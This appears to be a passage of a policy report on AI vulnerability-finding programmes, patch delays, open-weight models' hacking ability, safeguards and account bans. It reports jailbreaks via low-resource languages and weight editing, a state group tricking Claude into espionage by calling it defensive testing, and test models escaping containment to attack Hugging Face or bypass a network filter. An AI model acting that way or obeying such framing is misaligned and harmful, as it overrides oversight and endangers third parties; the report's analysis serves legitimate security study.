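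The unchanged number is still mildly good news. Publishing a flaw also informs attackers, so doubling the number of published flaws could have led to more attacks, but there is no sign that it did. Microsoft's record for most of 2026 looks similar. *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026), a count by the IT company KBY Technologies, found 4.7 times as many Microsoft flaws as in 2025, but Microsoft marked only 21 as exploited, compared with 23 the year before.

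Attackers have exploited two of the 442 flaws credited to Anthropic. That rate is unremarkable, since attackers use only a small fraction of all published flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) uses it to argue that the extra flaws never mattered, but a programme would produce the same low number whether it fixed harmless flaws or fixed dangerous ones before anyone attacked them.

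The number of zero-days would distinguish the two better. If defenders are finding flaws that attackers would otherwise have found and used, fewer zero-days should appear in their products. Mosk found no fall. He argues that one may come later, because attackers had probably prepared most of the zero-days they used in 2026 before the launch. The 13 firms also have only about four zero-days a month, so even a large proportional fall would be hard to detect in half a year.

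Attackers still find some flaws first. Broadcom, a launch partner, owns VMware, whose vCenter software manages companies' virtual servers. A suspected Chinese espionage group had been exploiting a flaw in vCenter since at least early September, more than two months before Broadcom released a fix, according to Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026). Google warns, according to the same roundup, that at least one group of attackers now uses AI to turn a new patch into a working attack with no human help. Such attacks were probably rarer in the months Mosk's results cover, so the number of exploited flaws may not stay flat.

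### Software made abroad

All 13 firms are American, so the study has no direct result for a foreign company that received the model. The foreign organisations that joined in June are unnamed, and Mosk cannot identify them in the data. Anthropic also selected large companies with strong security teams that could use a new tool quickly, so the launch partners are not a random sample. A smaller software maker in Vietnam or Poland might gain less from the same access because it has fewer people to check the findings, or more if nobody had searched its code carefully before.

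Software makers without access may still benefit from the researchers who move on to their code. Mosk followed 7,237 outside researchers who had found at least one flaw in 2024. He compared those who had worked only on the 13 firms' code with those who had not worked on it at all. Relative to the second group, the first group's reports on that code fell by 57% after the launch, while their reports on other non-Chinese vendors' code rose to about two and a half times the earlier level. The first group were as likely as before to report something in a given month, so they do not seem to have stopped looking for flaws.

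The total effect on other vendors is probably small. Before the launch, a researcher who worked mainly on the 13 firms' code found a flaw in other code about once every four years. If that rate rose to two and a half times that level for all 981 such researchers, they would find about 28 more flaws a month, while other non-Chinese vendors together published more than 3,000 a month. The size of the increase is also uncertain, with an interval from 12% to more than fivefold, and some of the researchers' move away from the 13 firms' code may have begun in 2025.

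Mosk does not report how many of those extra flaws were in software made outside the United States. Many of the other vendors, including Oracle and Adobe, are also American. The same researchers reported more flaws in Chinese products, but Mosk warns that this result is based on very few people.

Chinese law restricts how companies disclose flaws. If the authorities had tightened those rules in April, Chinese disclosures would have dropped and the American firms' growth would have looked too large by comparison. But Mosk found that Chinese firms published more of their own flaws after the launch, and that outside researchers received credit for more flaws in Chinese products. He cannot rule out that the authorities withheld flaws that never reached a public database.

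### What this means for users in other countries

People abroad use Windows, Chrome and Cisco's network equipment, so the extra fixes are available to them too. Criminals and spies also attack these kinds of product. A security executive told Krebs on Security that about four in ten of the flaws exploited in 2026 were in operating systems, browsers, servers and software on people's computers, where regular patching can close them quickly.

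The evidence on attacks is weaker for these users than for Americans. Mosk relies on two catalogues of exploited flaws, CISA's and VulnCheck's. CISA, which concentrates on US government networks, listed 72% of the exploited flaws in the 13 firms' products but only 6% of those in Chinese products. The first evidence of an attack on a Chinese product typically appeared 175 days after the flaw was published. Security companies and government agencies do much of the work of detecting attacks. If attackers used a published Windows flaw against offices in a country where few of these organisations operate, the attack might appear in the catalogues late or never.

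The larger gap is that Mosk has no data on when anyone installed a fix, in the United States or anywhere else. His data cover when a vendor released it and when a Linux distribution passed it on.

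## Why do known flaws stay open, and where do they stay open longest?

A known flaw stays open either because nobody has written a patch or because the people who run the software have not installed one. Anthropic publishes detailed figures on how many open-source flaws still lack a patch. Installation delays are harder to measure because they depend on millions of separate machines and the people who maintain them.

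### From 23,019 candidates to 75 patches

By 22 May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had reported 23,019 possible flaws in open-source projects and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Both figures are the model's output before human review. Six outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's staff, then checked some of the 6,202 by hand.

| High- or critical-severity flaws, 22 May | Number | Share |
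|---|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 | 27% of all candidates |
| Checked by people | 1,752 | 28% of the 6,202 |
| Real | 1,587 | 91% of those checked |
| Real, and high or critical in the reviewers' view | 1,094 | 62% of those checked |
| Reported to maintainers | 530 | not a share of the row above |
| Patched | 75 | 14% of those reported |

The 530 reported flaws are not simply a subset of the 1,094, because some were reported before anyone had checked them. Some maintainers wanted the findings without waiting for a review, so Anthropic sent them 1,129 unchecked reports, including 175 that the model had rated high or critical. People had checked the remaining 355 or so of the 530 before Anthropic reported them. Another 827 confirmed flaws were still waiting to be reported. Adding those to the 355 gives about 1,182, more than the 1,094 in the table, presumably because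 reviewers raised the severity of some flaws that the model had rated lower.

Maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had told them about, or 14%. Dividing 75 by all 6,202 suspected serious flaws gives about 1%, but that total includes flaws the maintainers had not been told about. It also overstates the number of serious flaws. If the unchecked findings are like the checked ones, about 3,900 of the 6,202 are real and serious.

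Anthropic gave three reasons for the small number of patches. Most reports were less than 90 days old, so maintainers still had time before the details became public. Some maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it, so Anthropic has to search the code for the fix and may miss it. Finally, maintainers already had more reports than they could handle.

### What had changed by November

Anthropic's later figures help separate these reasons. They cover flaws of every severity, so the comparison below uses the May figures for all severities too.

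| All severities | 22 May | 2 November |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched, as a share of those reported | 6% | 12% |

The share of reported flaws with a known patch doubled, but seven out of eight still had none. The 90-day window no longer explains this, because it had ended by 20 August for the whole first batch. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws reported by May, 61% of them would still lack one. Some of the rest were probably false alarms or duplicates, since most early reports went out unchecked, and maintainers may have fixed others quietly.

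The number of fixes is uncertain. VulnCheck found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's itemised public ledger, 15 more than in early September, while Anthropic's dashboard shows 629. VulnCheck compares its 217 with all 37,966 candidates, which makes the maintainers look far slower than they are, because nobody had told them about most of those candidates.

Much of the queue is at Anthropic and its contractors. By November people had reviewed 6,376 findings and judged 6,009 of them real, but the outside firms had reported only 1,862. On its dashboard, Anthropic attributes many of the unreported flaws to a lack of capacity. Others don't need a report because they are duplicates or bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. The count of reported flaws fell between October and November because Anthropic removed many duplicates from it (*About this dashboard*, 2026).

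If Anthropic finds a flaw but doesn't report it, others can still find and exploit it. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, has seen several bugs found with AI tools and then found again independently by another researcher. The team has decided to release fixes more often instead of saving them up. Attackers with similar tools could find the same bugs, so a long backlog of undisclosed flaws is a risk even if nothing leaks.

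### Who has time to write the patches

Maintainers had replied to 71% of Anthropic's reports by November. Many of those who had not replied do this work in their spare time. Gascón (2026), in *Newsletter #017*, writes that unpaid volunteers do most of the checking and patching of flaws in JavaScript software, which runs on a large share of websites. He works with the OpenJS Foundation team that assigns CVE numbers to such flaws. The team took a break from all security work from 17 September to 6 October, watching only for emergencies, and none came. September was still its busiest month on record, with 34 published flaws, although the team was on break for almost half the month.

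Tired maintainers can still act fast on a flaw that worries them. Stenberg (2026), in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*, explained that the team behind curl, the data-transfer program, had brought its next release forward by a few weeks because of one serious report. The release was also meant to fix 21 lesser flaws. To make such a decision, somebody has to recognise the serious report among all the others, and that takes longer as the number of reports grows.

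Anthropic was short of reviewers, so it launched OSS Scanner, which sends the model's findings straight to maintainers and leaves the checking to them. Before the launch, professional testers examined 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure, 11 were real but already known or duplicates, and one was wrong. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation found the reports as good as human-written ones, and sometimes better. He particularly valued reports that included a working exploit, because an engineer can confirm them immediately.

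The curl team had a worse experience. Stenberg says in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the first message from the service arrived on 5 November. By the next day he had 45 reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Of the 34 that curl had published by VulnCheck's count, the team rejected 19 as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity and had not yet decided on nine.

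Different standards partly explain the gap between one wrong finding in 97 and 19 rejections in 34. Anthropic's testers looked only at serious findings and checked whether each bug was real. A maintainer asks whether an attacker could ever reach the bug, and may reject a real one if not. Earlier AI scanners had also already found the easy bugs in curl's code. Each rejected report still takes up some of a volunteer's time.

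OSS Scanner sets no publication deadline for unchecked findings, which somewhat reduces the pressure on maintainers. Anthropic intends it for teams that already keep up with their serious reports and have time for more. If a project has one exhausted volunteer and a long queue of reports, the scanner only adds to that queue. Infobae's *Anthropic ofrece escaneos gratis de seguridad con IA para proyectos de software* (2026) reports that maintainers had submitted 116 applications by the time of the announcement.

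### Why a patch is dangerous until people install it

As with wolfSSL, attackers can find a flaw in open-source software by comparing the code before and after a patch. They work out what input triggers the flaw, write an exploit, and then search the internet for machines that still run the old version. Scanning programs can check all the roughly four billion addresses of the older internet addressing system in minutes.

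Writing an exploit used to take skill and time, which gave administrators a head start. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that AI is removing this head start. They cite a researcher who got a working attack by asking GPT-4 to analyse the patches for a flaw in Erlang's remote-login software. They also report that one of them had exploited several serious flaws within hours, using Claude Sonnet 3.5, the public descriptions and the history of the code. These are anecdotes and give no average time, but both models are much weaker than those of 2026. Google has since warned of attackers who let AI do this work without human help.

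A flaw in OpenSSH shows how little time administrators may have to install a fix. On some small Linux systems, the program accepted any sufficiently long password for accounts that should not accept passwords at all. Hackaday covered the bug in early November and reported a week later that attackers were already using it. One group broke into decoy computers run by the security company GreyNoise in Southeast Asia and installed a hidden program that AI appears to have written. Another firm saw attempts from 13 addresses in nine countries. On 9 November CISA gave US federal agencies three days to install the fix.

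Most flaws never become this urgent. By mid-November 2026, CISA had put only about 200 of the roughly 95,000 flaws published that year on its list of flaws that attackers use. An office with one administrator can sensibly start with that list, though it is less helpful for products that few American agencies run.

A patch can also point attackers to flaws it does not fix, because programmers tend to repeat their mistakes. Murphy and Stone give the example of SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing software. Days after Microsoft announced a patch for one flaw, Chinese state attackers were exploiting a similar one that had no patch yet, so even customers who had updated promptly were exposed.

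### Which organisations fall behind

Linux distributions passed on fixes within about a day in Mosk's study, so for many users most of the delay comes after a fix is available. Murphy and Stone divide organisations into a leading edge, such as Google, and a trailing edge with old software, few security staff and slow procedures. They place most companies nearer the trailing edge. They have no sample of their own, but cite a British government survey published in 2025 in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Most businesses without such a policy would need longer than the three days CISA allowed for the OpenSSH fix.

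A written policy doesn't show whether an organisation actually patches its software. A small shop may have no policy but use a laptop that updates itself every night. Equifax, an American credit-reporting company, had a policy. In March 2017 it learned of a serious flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications, and its staff installed the patch within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million people before Equifax noticed at the end of July.

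In 2017 the WannaCry attack spread through hundreds of thousands of Windows computers around the world, encrypting their files and demanding a ransom. Microsoft had released a patch about two months earlier, but the attack still badly disrupted Britain's National Health Service for a day. Britain is a rich country with a capable national cybersecurity agency, so national money and expertise do not guarantee that a hospital's computers are up to date.

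Many organisations neglected their updates for years without suffering for it. Murphy and Stone's explanation is that an attack used to take a skilled person's time, and few small organisations were worth it. AI reduces the skilled time needed. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, cite tests by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in which the best public models completed more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, at about £65 per attempt. None completed all of it, and the models were noisy enough for defenders to detect fairly easily, though that helps only organisations that monitor their networks. Woodward and Rogoyski also note that the AI-run attacks seen so far relied on unpatched systems, default passwords and exposed services, which are the weaknesses that trailing-edge organisations have.

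Well-staffed organisations also struggle to keep up with fixing flaws. Echo, a software security company, surveyed more than 80 senior security leaders in the United States in July 2026. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that 37% named finding more flaws than they can fix as the main barrier to securing the software they depend on. Only 11% planned to invest next in more scanning.

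None of these figures ranks countries by how fast they patch. A good comparison would scan for vulnerable copies of one product in many countries and record how quickly the vulnerable share fell in each country after the patch. Neither Murphy and Stone nor Woodward and Rogoyski do this. The British survey covers one country, and WannaCry happened nine years ago.

The supply of security staff gives an indirect indication. Gorsky (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity*, cites 2023 counts by ISC2, an association of security professionals. It counted 482,985 in the United States, 57,269 in South Africa and 8,352 in Nigeria. Relative to population, that is roughly one for every 700 Americans, every 1,100 South Africans and every 27,000 Nigerians. (Gorsky misdates the launch of Glasswing to 2025, but the staff counts do not depend on that.)

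Nigerian organisations probably install complicated updates more slowly than American ones because they have so few people to test them, but the counts of specialists do not establish this. For phones and browsers that update themselves, the number of specialists hardly matters. South Africa's figure is also a reason not to treat Africa as one case.

### Software that the programmes do not reach

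The flaws discussed so far have a patch, or at least a maintainer who might write one, but these programmes offer no prospect of a patch for much of the software that a country depends on. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* covers open-source code, and closed-source code only if Anthropic has permission to examine it. A ministry's tax system, or a payment system that a local firm wrote for three banks, will therefore not be searched for flaws unless someone with rights to the code arranges it. The ministry may lack those rights because the supplier kept them.

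Telecommunications equipment from China accounts for much of this gap in some countries. Gorsky cites an estimate that Huawei built about 70% of Africa's 4G networks, and says ZTE, another Chinese maker, is particularly important in Ethiopia. Anthropic's terms bar Chinese firms from its models, so neither company can use Mythos to check the equipment it sold there. Gorsky documents this dependence on Chinese equipment but does not identify a known flaw left open in Ethiopia's network.

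Huawei and ZTE can search their own code with other tools. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a British and American government assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose parameters anyone can download. Kimi K3 was clearly weaker at attacks than the leading American models, but it completed a 32-step simulated intrusion in one of ten attempts. A company with thousands of engineers and a similar model can find many of the flaws in its own code, though outsiders may not learn how many it fixes.

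Flaws also stay open in old versions of well-known products. In November Apple fixed at least nine flaws and also released the fixes for iOS 18, an older version of its phone software. Every vendor eventually stops fixing old versions. Attackers can then learn from the new version's patch about a flaw that the old version may share, and users of the old version have no fix to install.

Fixes for industrial equipment are slow to arrive even when the maker is willing to provide them. In 2014, researchers found Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that let attackers steal secrets from servers. Operators of ordinary web servers could update quickly, but makers of industrial control systems had to put the corrected code into their own products, test it thoroughly and release new firmware. Murphy and Stone write that this took weeks, and that some customers never got a fix because the maker had gone out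 of business.

The same could happen with flaws that Claude finds. Anthropic's dashboard lists high-severity flaws in open62541, an open-source library that lets industrial machines exchange data. As with wolfSSL in routers, the equipment maker has to supply the fix, and the factory then has to find a time to stop the machine to install it.

### What developers offer as a remedy

Anthropic said in June that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to fixing them and getting the fixes installed. It said many Glasswing partners were already using the model to write patches. The company's Claude Security product gives each finding a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, and a person must approve every patch.

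This is useful to an organisation that owns its code and employs programmers. A bank with a Claude Enterprise plan can repair its own payment system this way if it pays for the computing. A hospital that bought its records system from a local supplier has to persuade the supplier to do it.

Murphy and Stone doubted in 2025 that writing patches faster would help much. They cited Project Zero, Google's team that searches for software flaws, which says vendors met the deadline for 96.9% of the flaws it reported. This suggested that vendors were fast enough and that the delay came from customers who didn't install the patches. Anthropic's 12% is not directly comparable, because Project Zero reports far fewer flaws, many of them to large companies with paid security teams. AI-written patches may therefore help volunteers who have hundreds of reports to handle, but they do little for an office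 that ignores the patches it already has.

There is less money for maintainers than the headline sums suggest. Anthropic's $35 million in credits is for organisations that patch widely used projects, automate that work, or rebuild projects so that whole classes of attack no longer succeed. Credits can save a maintainer some hours of work, but they do not pay for the rest. Anthropic's $4 million in cash donations would come to less than $6,000 per project if divided equally among the 680 projects that have received its reports.

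To help with installing updates, developers offer mostly advice. Anthropic wants software vendors to make updating as easy as possible and to pester users who run versions with known flaws. AI could also keep a list of every program on a network and match it against newly published flaws. Murphy and Stone think this might have found the application that Equifax's staff forgot. But networks differ, so each organisation has to adapt the system to its own, and those with the oldest equipment face the most work.

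Equifax had received similar advice years before the attack, when auditors told it to automate its patching and keep a complete inventory of its systems, and set deadlines for this work. The company missed most of them.

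## What do withheld releases, safeguards and account bans do for other countries?

Withheld releases, safeguards and account bans can protect organisations in other countries without a local partner, even if their administrators have never heard of the programme. An organisation that never patches its software is still safer if attackers have no good model. But these measures apply only to the developer's own models, so their value to other countries depends on what else attackers can get.

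### How long a withheld release protects anyone

By withholding Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, Anthropic kept it from criminals in every country. That protection lasts until someone else releases a model about as good. Anthropic estimated in June that many other companies would have one between December 2026 and June 2027, and they could release it without safeguards against misuse.

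An open-weight model would end the protection most completely. Its developer publishes the parameters, so anyone with enough computing power can run a private copy, which the developer can neither monitor nor take back. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which people can use only through the developer's own service. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in July, reports a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

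AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, such as exploiting a flaw or working out what a program does without its source code, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as the best closed models of February. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese, matched a closed model released five months before it. AISI also ran each model ten times on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is almost seven months older. AISI gives this second result less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

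The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which rates the model's cyber ability as similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6 from four months earlier. But both institutes matched GLM-5.2 with closed models from before Mythos Preview. In April, AISI had seen one of the largest jumps in ability it had recorded, with Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It cautioned that its figures could not predict whether open models would repeat that jump.

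Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July, had not repeated it. CAISI (2026) and AISI jointly tested the model on the same simulated network and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives the American average on ExploitBench.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
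|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76.2% on average |
| Flaws used to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | not given | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks in ten attempts | not given | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

The network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so even the one complete attack shows only that Kimi K3 can break into a small, weakly defended company once it has a way in. The comparison also overstates how useful the American models are to an attacker, because the institutes switched off those models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so an attacker can use its full ability but only part of a stronger American model's.

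A month later the gap looked much smaller. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find vulnerabilities. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai considered the model so capable that it also withheld the parameters, though only for two weeks, to test and strengthen its controls. Meanwhile, it gave selected security partners access. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the parameters under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and change them.

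Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, wrote for Anthropic that models comparable with Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Supporting this, Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 produced complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview in 56. The difference could easily be chance. In another session, researchers used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser and combine them into an attack that could read files on a visitor's computer.

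If Anthropic is right, keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave other countries a little under five months, from 7 April to the end of August, before the first comparable open model appeared. In June, Anthropic had estimated that such a model was at least about six months away, but it came in about three.

There are reasons to doubt that the two models are equal. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its case for restricted access is stronger if open models are dangerous. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, puts GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models from six to seven months before August, in January or February, when Mythos Preview did not yet exist. An index of many tests and a single test of exploit-writing can both be right, since Z.ai had trained its model for this kind of work. Anthropic's June estimate was also about many companies,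 whereas GLM-5.3 came from one.

Closed models have improved since then. In December AISI reported on Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the research part of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 completed runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median cost of $168 per successful run for GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network.

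Britain's National Cyber Security Centre now assumes that open models lag by four to six months, and expects them to match Astra's cyber ability during 2027. They are already close on some tests. The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that an open DeepSeek model completed 73% of the tasks in two network-attack tests by the company Vals, compared with 81% for the OpenAI cyber model reserved for trusted partners. An attack with DeepSeek cost $2 to $3.

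Some of this ability already threatens people who update promptly, because a model can turn a published fix into an attack before users can install it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, took security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's source code but not yet shipped to users. GLM-5.3 turned them into working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from the victim.

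### Why restraint does not bind rivals

Anthropic's decision to withhold a model binds only Anthropic. A rival that releases a similar model gains users and publicity, while most of the harm from misuse falls on people who have nothing to do with that company. The US government has a voluntary framework for checking the cyber risk of certain closed models, but it leaves out open ones, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Even if the framework covered open models, the US government could not require a company in China to take part.

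Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai justified publishing GLM-5.3 by arguing that open-source developers and smaller security teams should have advanced defensive tools, instead of a few closed-model companies controlling them. A foreign organisation that Anthropic or OpenAI has turned down can download the model and search its own code without asking anyone.

People who defend restraint against the charge that it is futile usually reply that even a temporary delay is useful. Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, developed this reply in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She observes that the first developer to reach a new capability spends heavily on it, and that the cost of matching it then drops quickly as hardware and training methods improve. Trying to stop the spread for good would therefore take ever more intrusive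 control over computing and research. But the first developer's results show everyone what is coming. Toner calls the time between that warning and the general spread of the capability an "adaptation buffer", and wants governments and companies to use it to build defences.

On this view, Anthropic's restraint was worthwhile if defenders used the five months well. Mozilla did, because months before GLM-5.3 existed it had fixed the flaws that Mythos Preview found in Firefox.

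The main objection is that rivals decide how long the buffer lasts and do not wait for the slowest defenders. Papadatos, a critic of open releases quoted by The Next Web, says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot. Anthropic's own records support this objection, since most of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch two months after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's parameters.

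The buffer also helps some defenders more than others. AISI describes it as preparation time for those with access to the most capable closed systems. A software company in California could use Mythos Preview to search its code for vulnerabilities during those months, while a ministry outside the programme could take only ordinary precautions, such as replacing old equipment. Even these may not be finished in time, because many governments need more than five months to buy a new server.

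This objection weakens Toner's argument but does not refute it. A short delay is better than none, and the ministry would have been no better off if Anthropic had released the model in April. But the delay does little for such organisations unless somebody also gives them tools, money or staff while it lasts.

### Safeguards and the languages they work in

A closed model's safeguards apply wherever the model is used. They can hinder a criminal who uses a public Claude model against a bank in Jakarta, so the bank gets some protection without being a customer. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, depending on the technique, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic designed the test and sells Claude, and government testers have found weaknesses in Anthropic's filters before. It is still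 plausible that Claude's safeguards are harder to bypass, because a developer that runs the model itself can check each request and answer, and can repair a filter when somebody gets round it.

A developer loses those options once it releases an open model. Z.ai had added several layers of protection to GLM-5.3, including request screening and training to refuse malicious tasks. Screening works only when people use the model through a service that applies it. Refusal training stays in the downloaded copy, but users can weaken it by altering the parameters. Anthropic's researchers did this and found that GLM-5.3 kept most of its normal abilities. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by trying again.

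A closed model's safeguards may also be weaker in some languages. Developers train models mostly on English and a few other large languages, and refusals learned in those languages do not always carry over to others. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into Zulu, Scots Gaelic, Hmong and Guarani. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to at least one of the four translations for 79% of the requests, compared with less than 1% for the English originals. Current models are far better at these languages, so the figure is a poor guide to today's failure rate.

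National institutes have since tested the problem together, in an exercise led by Singapore with partners that included Japan, Kenya and France. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* reports the results of trying more than 6,000 translated prompts on two open-weight models in ten languages, among them Kiswahili, Telugu, Farsi and Malay. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to get around the models' safeguards, but hacking was not a separate category. How well the safeguards worked depended on the language and the kind of harm. Automated judges were also less reliable in some languages than in others, which matters because developers use such judges to test their own safeguards.

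A safeguard that is weak in Telugu can also put people who don't speak Telugu at risk, because an attacker can write the request in Telugu and aim the resulting attack at a company in Chicago. Safeguards are what Hirshleifer calls a weakest-link good, since the worst-protected language sets the level of protection for everyone. Speakers of smaller languages face an added risk of fraud when safeguards are weak in their language, because a scammer who wants to deceive people in Kiswahili needs a message in Kiswahili. For exploits, a filter that examines the code a model writes may depend less on the language of the request.

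### What account bans stop

The best-known account ban followed an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Woodward and Rogoyski describe how the operators built a system around Anthropic's coding agent and told the model it was doing defensive security tests. The model then did an estimated 80% to 90% of the hands-on work, which included finding and exploiting weaknesses, collecting passwords, moving through the victims' networks and sorting the stolen data. The group went after about thirty targets in technology, finance, chemicals and government, and got into a small number of them.

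Anthropic said it investigated for about ten days, closed accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It did not name the targets or say which countries' authorities it had told. A warning can be very useful to a victim abroad, who may not know about the break-in. But outsiders cannot check whether every victim was warned, and Anthropic decided for itself when a warning was appropriate.

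Independent analysts questioned how new the attack was. The group used simple, mostly open-source tools, and the novelty was in the coordination and the number of targets. The model's output also included exaggerated findings and made-up results, so the operators had to check it. Other security researchers complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as internet addresses or file signatures, for defenders to look for on their networks. Governments abroad could learn from the disclosure that such attacks were possible, but it gave them little help in finding this one.

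The ban probably cut the campaign short, but it came too late for the organisations already broken into. Whether it protected anyone for long depends on what the group did next. In 2025 an attacker who lost access to Claude had to open new accounts or use a noticeably weaker model. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argues that capable open models change this, because criminals can run them privately, without an account that a developer could watch or close.

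Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026), in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, reviewed the abuse reports of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They found that attackers mostly used the models to speed up familiar work, such as gathering information, writing malicious software and composing phishing messages, and rarely to carry out new kinds of attack. But they also describe two cases from 2026 in which AI did much more. In one, an AI agent ran a whole ransomware operation by itself. In the other, an attacker used an open-source agent framework to break into Thailand's finance ministry without human guidance. Account bans don't protect Thailand from such an attack if the model behind the framework runs on the attacker's own computers.

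Bans are still worth having because many criminals will use whatever is easiest, and a hosted American model needs no expensive hardware. Each closed account also gives the developer evidence about how attackers work, which it can choose to share with foreign governments.

### When the developer's own models do the damage

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its most capable models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for developers all over the world. OpenAI was testing the models with reduced safeguards in an environment it believed to be isolated. They obtained login credentials, found a previously unknown vulnerability and reached Hugging Face's live systems. To defend itself against the closed developer's models, Hugging Face relied partly on GLM-5.2, an open Chinese model. In August Meta also said that its AI had hacked another company.

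Much of the press wrote that OpenAI's models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski object that this shifts the blame away from the people who reduced the safeguards and failed to isolate the test. The models were supposed to find complicated routes through a computer system, and nobody had reliably limited where those routes could lead. A model withheld from the public can therefore still put other countries at risk. The developer still runs it, often with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and a mistake in the test environment can expose any computer on the internet.

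OpenAI announced in August that it had responded by pausing part of its training for two weeks. The pause covered the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. In September, an agent in another training run got round a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could operate tools, until it was confident of additional safeguards.

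A pause of this kind protects foreign organisations from the developer's own agents while it lasts, and may delay the next increase in capability. But OpenAI decided when to begin it and what would count as safe enough to resume. Its competitors could keep training. By December AISI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model than the one OpenAI had begun to release in September.

Containing a model is hard even for careful testers. AISI ran its December tests with the internet switched off, so the models could not have reached a real company. But a configuration error in the simulated network's router gave the models more access than AISI intended, and they used that extra access.

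## Who gets access, who chooses them, and who is left out?

While a developer withholds a model from the public, only organisations it has approved can use the model to find flaws in their own systems. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, and most early members were American. The company has since admitted organisations abroad and opened part of the programme to applications. Applicants must still be in an eligible country, have an acceptable owner and meet Anthropic's security requirements.

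### From twelve members to about 200

Anthropic counts twelve launch partners, including itself, all based in the United States. Mosk notes that they are among the largest producers of the operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment that other companies depend on. Anthropic did not name the 40 or more other organisations that got access at the same time. Open-source maintainers could apply for access through a separate scheme, Claude for Open Source.

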